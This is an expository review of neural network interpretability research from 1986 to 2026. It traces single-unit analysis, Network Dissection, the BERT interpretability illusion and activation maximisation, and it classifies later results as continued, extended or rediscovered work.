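# Neural network interpretability before 2020 and what later research rediscovered

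## What was studied before 2020, and what counts as a rediscovery

Neural network interpretability is the study of what a trained neural network computes internally and why it gives the outputs it gives. The field exists because engineers write a training procedure that sets the numbers governing a network's behaviour but doesn't explain what those numbers do. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. It took shape after *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, March 2020) proposed studying networks as sets of "circuits". By then other researchers had been examining how networks work internally for more than thirty years, and some of their results have since reappeared under new names.

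### A network small enough to read

A network with nine units is enough to illustrate the basic vocabulary. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) trained one to decide whether a row of six binary digits is symmetrical about its middle, and printed its weights in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Six input units hold the row, two hidden units sit between input and output, and a single output unit should come on only for symmetrical rows.

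A unit holds one number, its activity. To compute it, unit j multiplies the activity of each unit feeding into it by the weight on that connection, adds up the results together with a constant called the bias, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

xⱼ = Σᵢ wⱼᵢ yᵢ + bⱼ,  yⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−xⱼ))

After training, the first hidden unit had weights of 14.2, −3.6, 7.2, −7.2, 3.6 and −14.2 from the six inputs, and the second had almost the same weights with the signs reversed. For the row 100001, the first hidden unit receives 14.2 − 14.2 = 0, and its negative bias keeps it off. The second stays off for the same reason, so the output unit, which has a positive bias, comes on. For the row 100000, the first hidden unit receives 14.2, comes on and suppresses the output. The weight sizes are in a ratio of about 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one half of the row gives a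 different sum, and only the mirror-image pattern on the other half cancels it.

A layer's activation vector lists the activities of all its units for one input. The hidden layer here has two units, both with low activity for a symmetrical row and one with high activity for any other row. Each unit responds to only half of the asymmetrical rows, so neither represents asymmetry alone, but their sum does. That sum is a direction, which is a weighted combination of units treated as one axis in the space of activation vectors. Asymmetry is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents, and it lies along that direction.

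The gradient gives the rate at which the error changes as each weight rises, where the error is half the summed squared difference between actual and desired outputs. Back-propagation computes these rates layer by layer, starting from the output, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The symmetry network began with random weights between −0.3 and 0.3 and needed 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows. Researchers can also keep the weights fixed and continue the computation back to the input, which shows how an output would change if each pixel or word changed slightly. Several interpretability methods depend on this calculation.

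Larger networks connect their units in different ways. A convolutional network slides the same small sets of weights across an image, and each set produces a map of where its pattern occurs. Such a map is called a channel, and "unit" will refer to channels as well as single neurons. A recurrent network processes a sequence one item at a time and feeds its own hidden activity back in with each new item. A transformer, the design behind current language models, processes all the items of a sequence together and uses a mechanism called attention to move information between positions.

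### Four strands of earlier work

Connectionists, the psychologists and computer scientists who used networks as models of the mind, were examining trained networks in 1986. According to Bau's *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), they wanted to know whether a plausible model of the brain could find a reasonable algorithm from examples alone, and the symmetry network satisfied them because they could read the algorithm it had learned.

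Their other well-known case came from Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986). Hinton trained a network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian. In the version that Rumelhart and colleagues reported, the network learned 100 of 104 facts about family relationships, such as who Colin's aunt is, and then completed the other four correctly. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input contained no information about nationality or age. Yet one hidden unit came to separate the English from the Italians, another coded a person's generation, and a third coded the branch of the family. The researchers also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent at each update to make the surviving weights easier to interpret, an early example of changing training for interpretability.

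Between 1989 and 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied the approach to recurrent networks trained on artificial sentences. In *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, Belinkov and Glass credit him with methods still in use in 2018: plotting activity over time, clustering words by the hidden activity they produce, and projecting that activity onto dimensions that track properties such as singular and plural. In the 1990s, other groups extracted finite automata (simple machines with a fixed number of states) from recurrent networks.

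Work on interpreting vision networks took off after 2012, when a deep convolutional network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying photographs from the ImageNet collection. Bau describes the result as an earthquake, because it persuaded engineers to accept models that nobody had designed to be interpretable. Two years later, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that AlexNet had learned edge detectors in its early layers and progressively more complex patterns in its deeper ones. The 2012 starting date is approximate, since in 2009 Dumitru Erhan and colleagues had already published pictures of what higher-layer units respond to.

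A new wave of research on language networks began in about 2015, some 25 years after Elman's studies. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe how Andrej Karpathy and colleagues inspected recurrent networks by hand that year and found units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the start of focused research on linguistic structure in natural language processing to 2016. The main tool was the probe, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activation vectors. By 2018 the subject had its own workshop, BlackboxNLP, and a survey by Belinkov and Glass, who criticized most of the work for measuring correlation rather than causation, because a probe may find information that the network never uses. Some of this research borrowed openly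 from work on vision. *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016) discusses an earlier comparison of image networks trained from different random starting weights, and adapts existing methods to recurrent language networks.

Feature attribution developed alongside both, mostly between 2013 and 2017. An attribution method takes one output and divides responsibility for it among the parts of the input, often using the gradient. For an image, the result is a saliency map, which shows the parts that most affected the output. "Feature" here means a part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, not a property represented inside the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) list layer-wise relevance propagation, Grad-CAM, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients among the popular techniques. They consider it an advantage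 that users don't need to understand the network's internal structure. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, attribution was the dominant kind of interpretability research in computer vision by 2020.

### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that Chris Olah said he coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the analysis of circuits from saliency methods, which were then facing growing criticism. *Zoom In* draws a broader contrast. Olah and colleagues wrote that most interpretability research aimed at simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed instead to spend thousands of hours tracing individual units and weights, as a biologist studies cells. They were also answering sceptics who held that vision networks relied mainly on texture or on patterns imperceptible to people, and that observers were mistaken about units that seemed meaningful.

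They made three claims, with most of their evidence from InceptionV1, an image classifier of 2015.

Olah and colleagues claimed that features are the fundamental units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions, and that researchers can rigorously study and understand them. Often the direction is a single neuron. They conceded that many neurons do not correspond to a single feature. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called such neurons polysemantic and suspected superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons.

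Olah and colleagues claimed that weights connect features into circuits, subgraphs whose algorithms a person can read. For example, the weights of a car detector in InceptionV1 make it respond to windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. They stressed that such an account is falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will change.

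The universality claim was that analogous features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. The evidence was thin, and the group itself called it anecdotal. It had seen curve detectors and one other family of simple detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. The front page of the article series in Distill, an online journal, also described its contents as early-stage exploratory research.

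Olah and colleagues wrote that others had already suggested versions of the claims about features and universality, and they cited earlier comparisons of networks. The most original claim was therefore the one about circuits, that a person can follow an algorithm through the weights of a large network trained on photographs, from one layer of features to the next. This was a real departure in computer vision but less of one in language research, where people had spent several years relating behaviour to particular units, layers and directions, and had begun to test some of those relations by intervention. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the language research community, call the later move of mechanistic interpretability into language "a direct continuation of the existing field", though they grant that its work on pairs of cooperating attention components went beyond what their colleagues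 had done. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) gives a similar account, in which language researchers were mostly unaware of the mechanistic work, and probing later came to count as mechanistic although the method is much older than that label.

Five of the 44 entries in the reference list of *Zoom In* concern language networks or word vectors. The oldest entry about any artificial network is Erhan's 2009 report, so the list includes none of the earlier connectionist studies.

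### Five verdicts and their tests

Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, distinguished scientists who independently reach the same result at nearly the same time from a scientist who unknowingly repeats a discovery someone else made years earlier. Only the second case can count as a rediscovery here, and a missing citation is not enough to establish one. For each pair of early and later results, we check the dates, whether both works make the same claim or measure the same quantity, and whether the later paper cites the earlier one.

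| Verdict | Dates | Claim or quantity | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued | The early work clearly came first | The later paper applies the same method or pursues the same claim | It builds on the early work openly |
| Extended | The early work clearly came first | The later paper adds a measurement, a causal test or a kind of network that the early work lacked | It cites the early work |
| Rediscovered | The early work was in print well before | The two results match in substance | The later paper gives no credit |
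| Overlooked | The early work was in print well before | The early result bears on a question that later researchers asked, but they neither used it nor reached it again | Later papers on the question omit it |
| New | No earlier publication qualifies | No known earlier work makes the claim or measures the quantity | There is nothing to credit |

A single early method can earn different verdicts against different successors. "New" is always provisional, since one forgotten paper is enough to overturn it.

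The middle column matters most, because resemblance is easy to find. For example, what Olah and colleagues claimed in 2020 about the circuits of InceptionV1 was new, although their work shares a style of explanation with the symmetry network that Rumelhart and colleagues published in 1986. In both cases researchers read an algorithm off trained weights, and the later publication does not cite the earlier one. Rumelhart and colleagues showed that a nine-unit network had learned a legible solution to a toy problem. Olah and colleagues claimed that people could read a network trained on photographs, with features that nobody had specified in advance, which does not follow from the earlier result.

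Work from 2020 itself is hard to classify as earlier or later. Activation patching, which replaces an internal activity with its value from another input and measures the change in output, is now a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda's widely read 2022 guide to the field credited it to a paper of that year by Kevin Meng and colleagues. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups, led by Jesse Vig and Atticus Geiger, had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Those papers date from the same year as *Zoom In*, so they ran in parallel with the circuits programme and were neither precursors to it nor products of it. The same holds for Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas's 2020 study of units that respond to several concepts, and for the "logit lens", a way of reading a language model's intermediate predictions that a pseudonymous blogger posted in 2020. Whether Meng's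 paper is a rediscovery depends on what Meng and colleagues presented as new and whom they cited, not on the error in Nanda's guide.

A later paper counts as a rediscovery only if it fails to cite an earlier one and also presents the earlier paper's finding as its own. A missing citation is not enough, because a field can absorb an idea so thoroughly that people stop naming its source. Sociologists of science call this "obliteration by incorporation", as Muller explains in *A Mertonian Toolkit*. In *Zoom In*, for example, Olah and colleagues call it "a widely accepted fact" that the first layer of a vision network learns Gabor filters, which are small striped patterns that respond to edges, and they cite nobody for it. This is not a rediscovery, because they present it as common knowledge rather than as their own finding.

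## Finding out what a single unit responds to

The simplest way to interpret a unit is to find out which inputs activate it. Hinton could read this directly from the weights of the family-tree network he trained in 1986, without searching through inputs. The weight from Colin's input unit to a hidden unit showed how strongly Colin activated it, and 24 such weights, one for each person, described its response to everybody. Hinton drew the weights as black and white rectangles, with the English people in one row and their Italian counterparts beneath, and read them by eye.

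The network had only a few units to interpret. The inputs for people fed into six hidden units, and the inputs for the 12 relationships fed into another six. Both groups fed into a central layer of 12 units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one for each possible answer. The unit for generation had three levels of activity, with the intermediate level for the middle generation. None of the six people units coded a person's sex. Words such as "aunt" and "father" already determine the sex of the person in the answer, so the sex of the person in the question doesn't help predict it. One of the six relationship units did code the sex of the answer.

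Hinton also proposed a cautious definition of what a unit represents, in which a researcher lists the people for whom the unit is active instead of claiming that its activity means "this person is old". He wrote that this avoids "awkward questions about whether the network really understands" the concept. The weight shrinkage he used to make the network more readable sometimes had the side effect of making two units share a function that one could have performed. It penalises the sum of the squared weights, and two weights of half the size add less to the penalty than one of full size, since (0.5w)² + (0.5w)² < w².

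### The inputs that excite a unit most

Hinton's shortcut doesn't work for a network that classifies photographs. Its inputs are pixels, which mean little individually, and the weights into a deep unit connect it to other hidden units. Researchers instead run a large collection of images through the network and sort them by how strongly they activate one unit. If the top ten all show dogs, they call the unit a dog detector.

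Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wrote the method as a formula:

x′ = arg max ⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩, taken over all images x in a held-out set

Here φ(x) is the activation vector of image x, and eᵢ is a vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, so the product in angle brackets is the activity of unit i. The group credited the method to earlier vision papers, so the verdict on it is "continued". The method also shares its logic with Hinton's list of people, but nobody claimed that logic as new.

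Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ in the formula with a random vector v, to find the images whose activations lie furthest along a random direction. They tried this on a network that reads handwritten digits and on AlexNet. In the digit network, one unit responded most strongly to digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and the digits furthest along one random direction had a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top-ranked photographs also seemed to belong together, both for single units and for random directions. The researchers concluded that units are no better than random directions for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the space of activation vectors as a whole.

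If that is right, labelling units is arbitrary, since any other set of axes would do as well. But Szegedy and colleagues offered only rows of pictures as evidence. They gave no score and did not show what a viewer would see in ten randomly chosen images. The claim was new for image networks, though they credited Tomas Mikolov and colleagues with a similar and stronger conclusion about word vectors.

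### Network Dissection

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) used a measurement instead of a human viewer to determine what a unit responds to. Bau, Zhou and colleagues first merged several image collections, in which people had already labelled what was where, into a dataset called Broden. A longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), lists 1,197 concepts in Broden, covering colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several. For example, a pixel on a black cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

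For each unit k, the researchers ran every image through the network and recorded the unit's map of activity. They set a threshold Tₖ that the activity exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions in all images. Because the map is coarser than the photograph, they enlarged it to the same size by interpolation, then marked every pixel where it reached the threshold. This gives a mask Mₖ(x), which shows where in image x the unit is strongly active. The human labels supply another mask, L_c(x), which shows where concept c appears. The score compares the two:

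IoU(k, c) = Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σₓ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

The vertical bars count pixels. The numerator counts pixels in both masks, and the denominator counts pixels in at least one, hence the name "intersection over union". Both sums include only images with at least one label of the same category as c, because some of the original collections lack certain kinds of label. The score is 1 if the masks coincide everywhere and 0 if they never overlap. A unit counts as a detector if its score exceeds 0.04, and its label is the concept with the highest score.

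Suppose that a unit's masks cover 60,000 pixels, dogs cover 90,000, and 30,000 pixels belong to both. The union is 60,000 + 90,000 − 30,000 = 120,000, so the score is 30,000 / 120,000 = 0.25. This is a high score, similar to those of a dog unit (0.216) and a train unit (0.293) that Bau and colleagues print as examples. If only 6,000 pixels belonged to both, the union would grow to 144,000 and the score would fall to 0.042. The unit would still pass, even though nine-tenths of its active pixels would not be on a dog. The cut-off is therefore lenient, though Bau and colleagues found that moving it changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks.

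The formula also penalises concepts that cover large areas. If a unit is active on 0.5 per cent of the pixels and a concept covers 10 per cent of the pixels, the score cannot exceed 0.05, even if every active pixel falls on the concept.

The group compared networks by counting each layer's "unique detectors", the different concepts that at least one unit detects. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to grey photographs had almost no colour detectors. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activity during training, raised accuracy from 50.0 to 50.5 per cent but left far fewer detectors. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object-recognition network to recognise scenes, one unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector.

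### The rotation test and the human check

Szegedy and colleagues had concluded that random directions are as interpretable as individual units. Bau and colleagues quoted this conclusion as the default assumption and tested it. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. The rotation replaced each unit with a weighted mixture of all 256 while preserving every distance and angle between activation vectors. The number of unique detectors fell by 80 per cent, whereas it would have stayed roughly the same if the conclusion were correct. Smaller rotations produced smaller falls.

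The rotation destroyed no information. If f(x) is the layer's activation vector and g is the rest of the network, the output is g(f(x)). A network that receives the rotated vector r = Qf(x) can compute g(Qᵀr), which undoes the rotation and gives exactly the same output. Zhou and colleagues also retrained AlexNet's upper layers from scratch on top of a fixed lower part, and reached 51.9 per cent accuracy with the original vectors and 51.7 per cent with rotated ones. A network can therefore classify about as well with hardly any units that match a named concept, so good performance alone does not explain why trained networks have so many. Network Dissection extended the 2013 work but reached the opposite conclusion.

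The answers differed because the two groups measured different things. A viewer sees only the ten or so images that rank highest along a direction. If these all show heads, the viewer can't tell whether the direction responds equally well to wheels and lamps further down the ranking, or whether it misses most of the heads in the collection. Both failures lower the IoU score, because the wheels and lamps enlarge the unit's mask, the missed heads remain in the concept's mask, and the union includes both masks. Zhou and colleagues found such a case after a rotation. Judging by its top images, one mixture of units looked like a consistent head detector, but its score over the whole collection was lower than that of the best single unit.

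The viewer also has more freedom to find a pattern, because Network Dissection is limited to a fixed list of concepts. Anyone can describe ten digits as having "a loop at the lower left" after seeing them. That freedom can mislead the viewer, but Network Dissection gives a low score to a unit that detects something missing from Broden. The 80 per cent fall is good evidence that units match named concepts better than random directions do across a whole collection of images, but it doesn't establish that the rotated directions are meaningless.

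To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters 15 images for each unit, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of them. In conv5, the raters accepted 71 per cent of the automatic labels and 91 per cent of the human-written ones. Both figures cover only the 194 of 256 units for which raters had agreed with an earlier human description. The gap was widest in the first layer, at 37 against 82 per cent, where Broden has too few words for simple patterns. In Zhou and colleagues' breakdown of the conv5 result, raters accepted 75 per cent of the automatic labels for objects but only 39 per cent for textures. The raters again saw only the top images, so the check tested whether a label fits only a unit's strongest responses.

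### Single units in networks that process text

With text, a researcher can see a unit's whole range of activity by colouring every character of a passage according to how active the unit is there. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, did this with LSTMs, recurrent networks whose units have a memory cell and learned gates that control when to store, erase or reveal its contents. They trained the networks to predict the next character, some in *War and Peace* and others in the source code of the Linux operating system.

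One cell began each line with a high value that decayed with every character until the next line, so it measured position in the line. Others were active inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets that follow an "if" in program code, and another grew more active as the code's indentation deepened. The quotation cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, which was unexpected because training carried error information back only 100 characters and so could not directly reward a longer memory. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell had learned from short quotations and then generalised to longer ones. Gate statistics showed that some cells almost never erased their contents, which supported the idea of long memory.

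The illustrated cells were selected examples, so they show that readable cells exist but not how common they are. Karpathy and colleagues knew of no earlier demonstration on real data. The closest related work they named was a 2013 study by Michiel Hermans and Benjamin Schrauwen, which looked at how such networks close brackets. The evidence so far suggests the finding was new. Hinton's nationality unit came 29 years earlier, but it did not show that a network trained on ordinary text would form such units.

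The best-known unit of this kind was found in a different way. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units only to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without labels for whether a review was favourable. They then trained a linear probe to make that judgement, using a penalty that pushes most of the probe's weights towards zero. The remaining weights led them to one unit.

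A single threshold on that unit's activity classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews correctly. A probe using all 4,096 units did little better, at 92.88 per cent. When the researchers held the unit at its positive or negative extreme, the network wrote mostly favourable or unfavourable reviews, respectively.

This is much stronger evidence than a row of top examples. The test covered every review in a standard test set, including those that left the unit half active, and the comparison with the full layer showed how much information lay elsewhere. But the evidence is narrower in scope, because Radford and colleagues started from a property and looked for a unit. They learned that the unit separates favourable from unfavourable reviews, but not what else it might respond to. The network had also seen only product reviews, and its performance levelled off on reviews of businesses, where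 qualities such as hospitality and atmosphere matter. The result was new because earlier work had found units for visible marks such as brackets, while this one tracked an abstract judgement. In 2019, according to Barez and colleagues, Fahim Dalvi and colleagues used the weights of probes to find such neurons automatically.

### Formulas and sentences as labels

Network Dissection gives each unit one label, even when the unit clearly responds to more than one concept. For example, Bau and colleagues labelled one unit "dog", with an IoU score of 0.152, although it also responds to horses. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas kept the IoU score but allowed labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

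In the invented example above, the label "dog" scored 0.25. Suppose that horses cover another 40,000 pixels and that 20,000 of them fall within the unit's mask. The label "dog OR horse" then has an intersection of 50,000 and a union of 60,000 + 130,000 − 50,000 = 140,000, so it scores 0.36. Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are far too many formulas to try them all. The search starts from single concepts and keeps the ten best formulas. It then joins each one to further concepts, keeps the ten best results, and repeats this until the formulas reach a set length.

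Mu and Andreas also applied the method to a network that judges whether one sentence follows from another, using the presence of particular words or parts of speech as concepts. This extends the method beyond image networks, and the verdict is "extended". However, a longer formula can always score at least as well as the best shorter one, so a rising score doesn't prove that the extra terms describe anything the network uses. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, points out that Mu and Andreas did not check whether their explanations were true to the network.

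*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) labels several ranges of a unit's activity separately, instead of labelling only the highest range. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduces a search that is guaranteed to find the best-scoring formula, and gives an example that beam search had missed. Both methods still need labelled data. *CoSy* (2024) notes that Network Dissection and its compositional successor require images with marked regions and apply mainly to convolutional networks.

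In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI avoided the fixed list by having a language model write the labels. They gave GPT-4 passages of text along with the activity of one neuron from an older model, GPT-2, at each point in the passage, and GPT-4 wrote a short description. GPT-4 then used only that description to predict the neuron's activity on further passages, and the score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activity. To score well, a label had to account for where the neuron was inactive as well as where it was active. The method extends Network Dissection by replacing its 1,197 concepts with an open vocabulary and its measure of mask overlap with a test of prediction.

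### The illusion in BERT

Using a label to predict a unit's responses to further text tests the label only if that text is varied enough. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) had already shown how much this matters in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They studied the final layer of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. This layer represents each sentence by 768 numbers, and for each number they looked for the sentences where it was highest.

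The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Those from a collection of novels described people handling objects, such as a man taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. Anyone who used only one of these collections would have labeled the neuron confidently, but the label would have depended on the collection.

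To find out how general this was, annotators examined sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, 82 per cent of the sets from random directions, and 14 per cent of the sets of sentences drawn at random. The patterns changed between collections, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections.

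Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion mainly to geometry. BERT places similar sentences close together, and each of the four collections occupies its own region of the space, which a linear classifier can tell apart from the others. The sentences furthest along any direction within one region therefore tend to be similar, and a viewer who notices the similarity wrongly concludes that the direction stands for what they share. The group tested this explanation by comparing the distances between a neuron's top sentences with the distances to their nearest neighbours. On their measure, neurons with a visible pattern scored 0.026 on average and neurons without one scored 0.010. Overeager annotators also contributed, since some found almost three times as many patterns per direction as others did.

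Some directions did have a stable meaning. The researchers divided the sentences into five bands by a neuron's activity and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less frequent from one band to the next. In any single collection, this held for between 23 and 30 per cent of the pairs of neurons and words, compared with 1.7 per cent by chance. It held in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of pairs, which is far more than would occur by chance but a small fraction of the share found in any one collection.

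Bolukbasi and colleagues' finding of equal rates for neurons and random directions repeats a result that Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013, but adds a baseline and a count. They cite the 2013 paper only for finding neurons that respond to related inputs, a finding that the same paper went on to undermine. Because they cite the paper, their result counts here as "extended" rather than "rediscovered", even though they credit it with the wrong finding. They were the first to show that a neuron's apparent meaning changes with the collection of text. Their geometric explanation may also account for the 2013 pictures, but they worked only on text and left images to later research.

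They advised testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) followed this advice in a study of neurons that promote a particular next word. It took the top examples for each neuron from at least two parts of The Pile, a large, mixed collection of text. It acknowledges that the illusion could still arise for a neuron that peaks in only one kind of text.

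### The return to neurons in 2025 and 2026

Results like these, together with the polysemantic units described in "Zoom In", led many researchers to give up on single neurons and turn to sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of directions for a layer. Recent work has partly returned to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that the neurons in a language model's MLP layers, the parts of a transformer that process each position in the text separately, provide as sparse a description as the directions from sparse autoencoders.

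Researchers used gradients to trace which neurons in a language model contributed to an output. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether the model made a verb agree with its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the step from city to state, and the researchers could change the answer by altering those neurons' activity.

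This does not contradict the result on BERT, because "neuron" means different things in the two studies. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined the numbers that represent a sentence at the end of the network, each of which sums contributions from many components. In an MLP layer, a nonlinear function is applied to each neuron separately, so rotating the layer's axes before that step would change what the network computes. This is a reason to expect training to line features up with MLP neurons, and there is no equally direct reason to expect the same for the numbers in the final layer. The comparison with sparse autoencoders was new, because that method did not yet exist when the earlier unit studies appeared. It addresses a much older doubt, which Arora and colleagues credit to the connectionist Paul Smolensky, who argued in 1986 that concepts need not line up with individual units.

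According to *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), Nick Cammarata, a co-author of "Zoom In", later proposed that many neurons seem to respond to unrelated things because the network has generalised repeatedly from one pattern to related ones. On this view, a neuron may have a single meaning that a short label fails to capture. The paper also cites 2025 work that found small sets of neurons carrying out rules of thumb for arithmetic, such as detecting whether a number in the sum falls within a certain range.

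Another approach, like Hinton's weight shrinkage, changes the training so that neurons become easier to read. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The researchers then removed everything that a given task did not need, and what remained often included neurons that matched natural concepts. The models became less capable as their weights became sparser. Hinton had a similar aim, but he left every connection in place and studied a toy problem, so the later result counts as new. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, disputes that result with four lines of evidence that the removal procedure leaves circuits that do not reflect how the full model performs the task.

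## Images synthesised to excite a unit, and the case of curve detectors

Sorting photographs or sentences by a unit's activity can only find inputs that somebody has already collected. Activation maximisation constructs a new input instead. A researcher starts from random pixels and, with the network's weights fixed, computes the gradient of the unit's activity with respect to the pixels. The researcher then changes each pixel's value slightly in the direction that raises the activity, and repeats these steps until the activity stops rising.

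Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, named the method and wrote it as a search:

x* = arg max hᵢⱼ(θ, x), taken over all images x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here hᵢⱼ is the total input to unit i of layer j, θ stands for the fixed weights, and ‖x‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values. The researchers set ρ to the average of ‖x‖ over the training images. Without a limit like this, the search could raise the activity just by increasing the contrast. For a first-layer unit, the total input is w·x + b, and the best image of size ρ is ρw/‖w‖, which is a picture of the unit's weights. Researchers had printed such pictures for years. The search produces similar pictures for deeper units, whose weights connect to other units instead of pixels.

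Erhan and colleagues tried it on two kinds of network, trained without labels on handwritten digits and on photographic patches of 12 × 12 pixels. Deeper units produced gratings, corners and shapes resembling digits. For each unit they ran the search from nine random starting images, and most runs ended at roughly the same picture. This surprised them because nothing guarantees that a deep unit's activation has a single peak. When they fed the finished pictures back to the network, each mostly excited the unit it was made for. On patches of 20 × 20 pixels, the search no longer settled on a single picture.

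They believed the method was new, but the calculation behind it was 23 years old. Linden (1992), in *Re: Network Inversion*, a message to an online newsgroup, traced it to Ronald Williams, a co-author of the 1986 back-propagation paper. Also in 1986, Williams trained a network on pronunciation data and then ran the errors back to its input layer. Linden wrote that others, including himself, later reached the idea independently. Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, searched for an input that brings the network's output as close as possible to a chosen target. They found that the answer depends on the starting point and listed feature detection among the uses.

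Erhan and colleagues cited none of these papers in 2009, so they rediscovered the gradient search over inputs. Their objective, the activity of one hidden unit in a deep network, provisionally counts as new. Later work, including the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), credits them with the whole method.

### Keeping the image recognisable

In 2012 a team led by Quoc Le applied the method to a much larger network, trained on 10 million unlabelled stills from YouTube videos. Le's team used a separate set of labelled pictures to find the units that responded most to faces and to cats, and then synthesised an image for each, producing a ghostly face and cat. The cat unit became famous in the press as the "cat neuron". The work showed that a network could form a unit for a whole object without being trained on labels for that object.

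Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned to a network trained with labels, where each output unit already has a known class. They replaced the fixed size with a penalty:

arg max over I of S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

S_c(I) is the score of class c for image I, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on extreme pixel values. The search maximises the raw score instead of the final probability because it could raise the probability just by lowering the scores of the other classes.

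Without any penalty, the result looks like noise because many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large change in a unit's activity. One version of AlexNet takes in 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers, and for small changes to an image, a unit's activity changes almost linearly with each of them. If changing one number by a single brightness level changes the activity by 0.01 on average, then changing every number by one level, each in the direction that increases the activity, raises it by about 1,546. A viewer would hardly notice the difference. Following the gradient therefore produces faint speckle across the whole image, which can excite a "dog" unit more than a well-drawn dog does.

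Most later improvements were ways of ruling this out. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, cleaned up the image after each step:

x ← r(x + η ∂aᵢ/∂x)

Here aᵢ is the unit's activity, η is the step size, and r is an operation that makes the image slightly more like a photograph. The operation can shrink all the pixel values to keep a few extreme ones from dominating, blur the image to remove speckle, or blank out pixels that hardly matter. Blurring also softens real edges, so other groups penalised differences between neighbouring pixels in a way that keeps edges sharp.

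In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Chris Olah, Alexander Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert combined several such techniques. They randomly shifted, rotated and rescaled the image before each step, so that only patterns robust to these changes survived. They adjusted the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which stops fine detail from growing fastest. They also optimised images in batches and favoured differences between them. Barez and colleagues count this work among the foundations of mechanistic interpretability.

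In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus instead started from a real photograph and traced a unit's activity back to the pixels responsible. According to Yosinski and colleagues, the resulting pictures led to a redesign with smaller filters, and the redesigned network achieved the best accuracy on ImageNet that year. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this procedure is the same as computing a gradient, except at layers that set negative values to zero. At those layers, the gradient passes back only through units whose original input was positive, whereas Zeiler and Fergus's method passes back only the positive part of the returning signal. From Simonyan and colleagues onwards, researchers in this line of work cited the earlier visualisation work and built on it, so the verdict is "continued".

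### Several pictures for one unit

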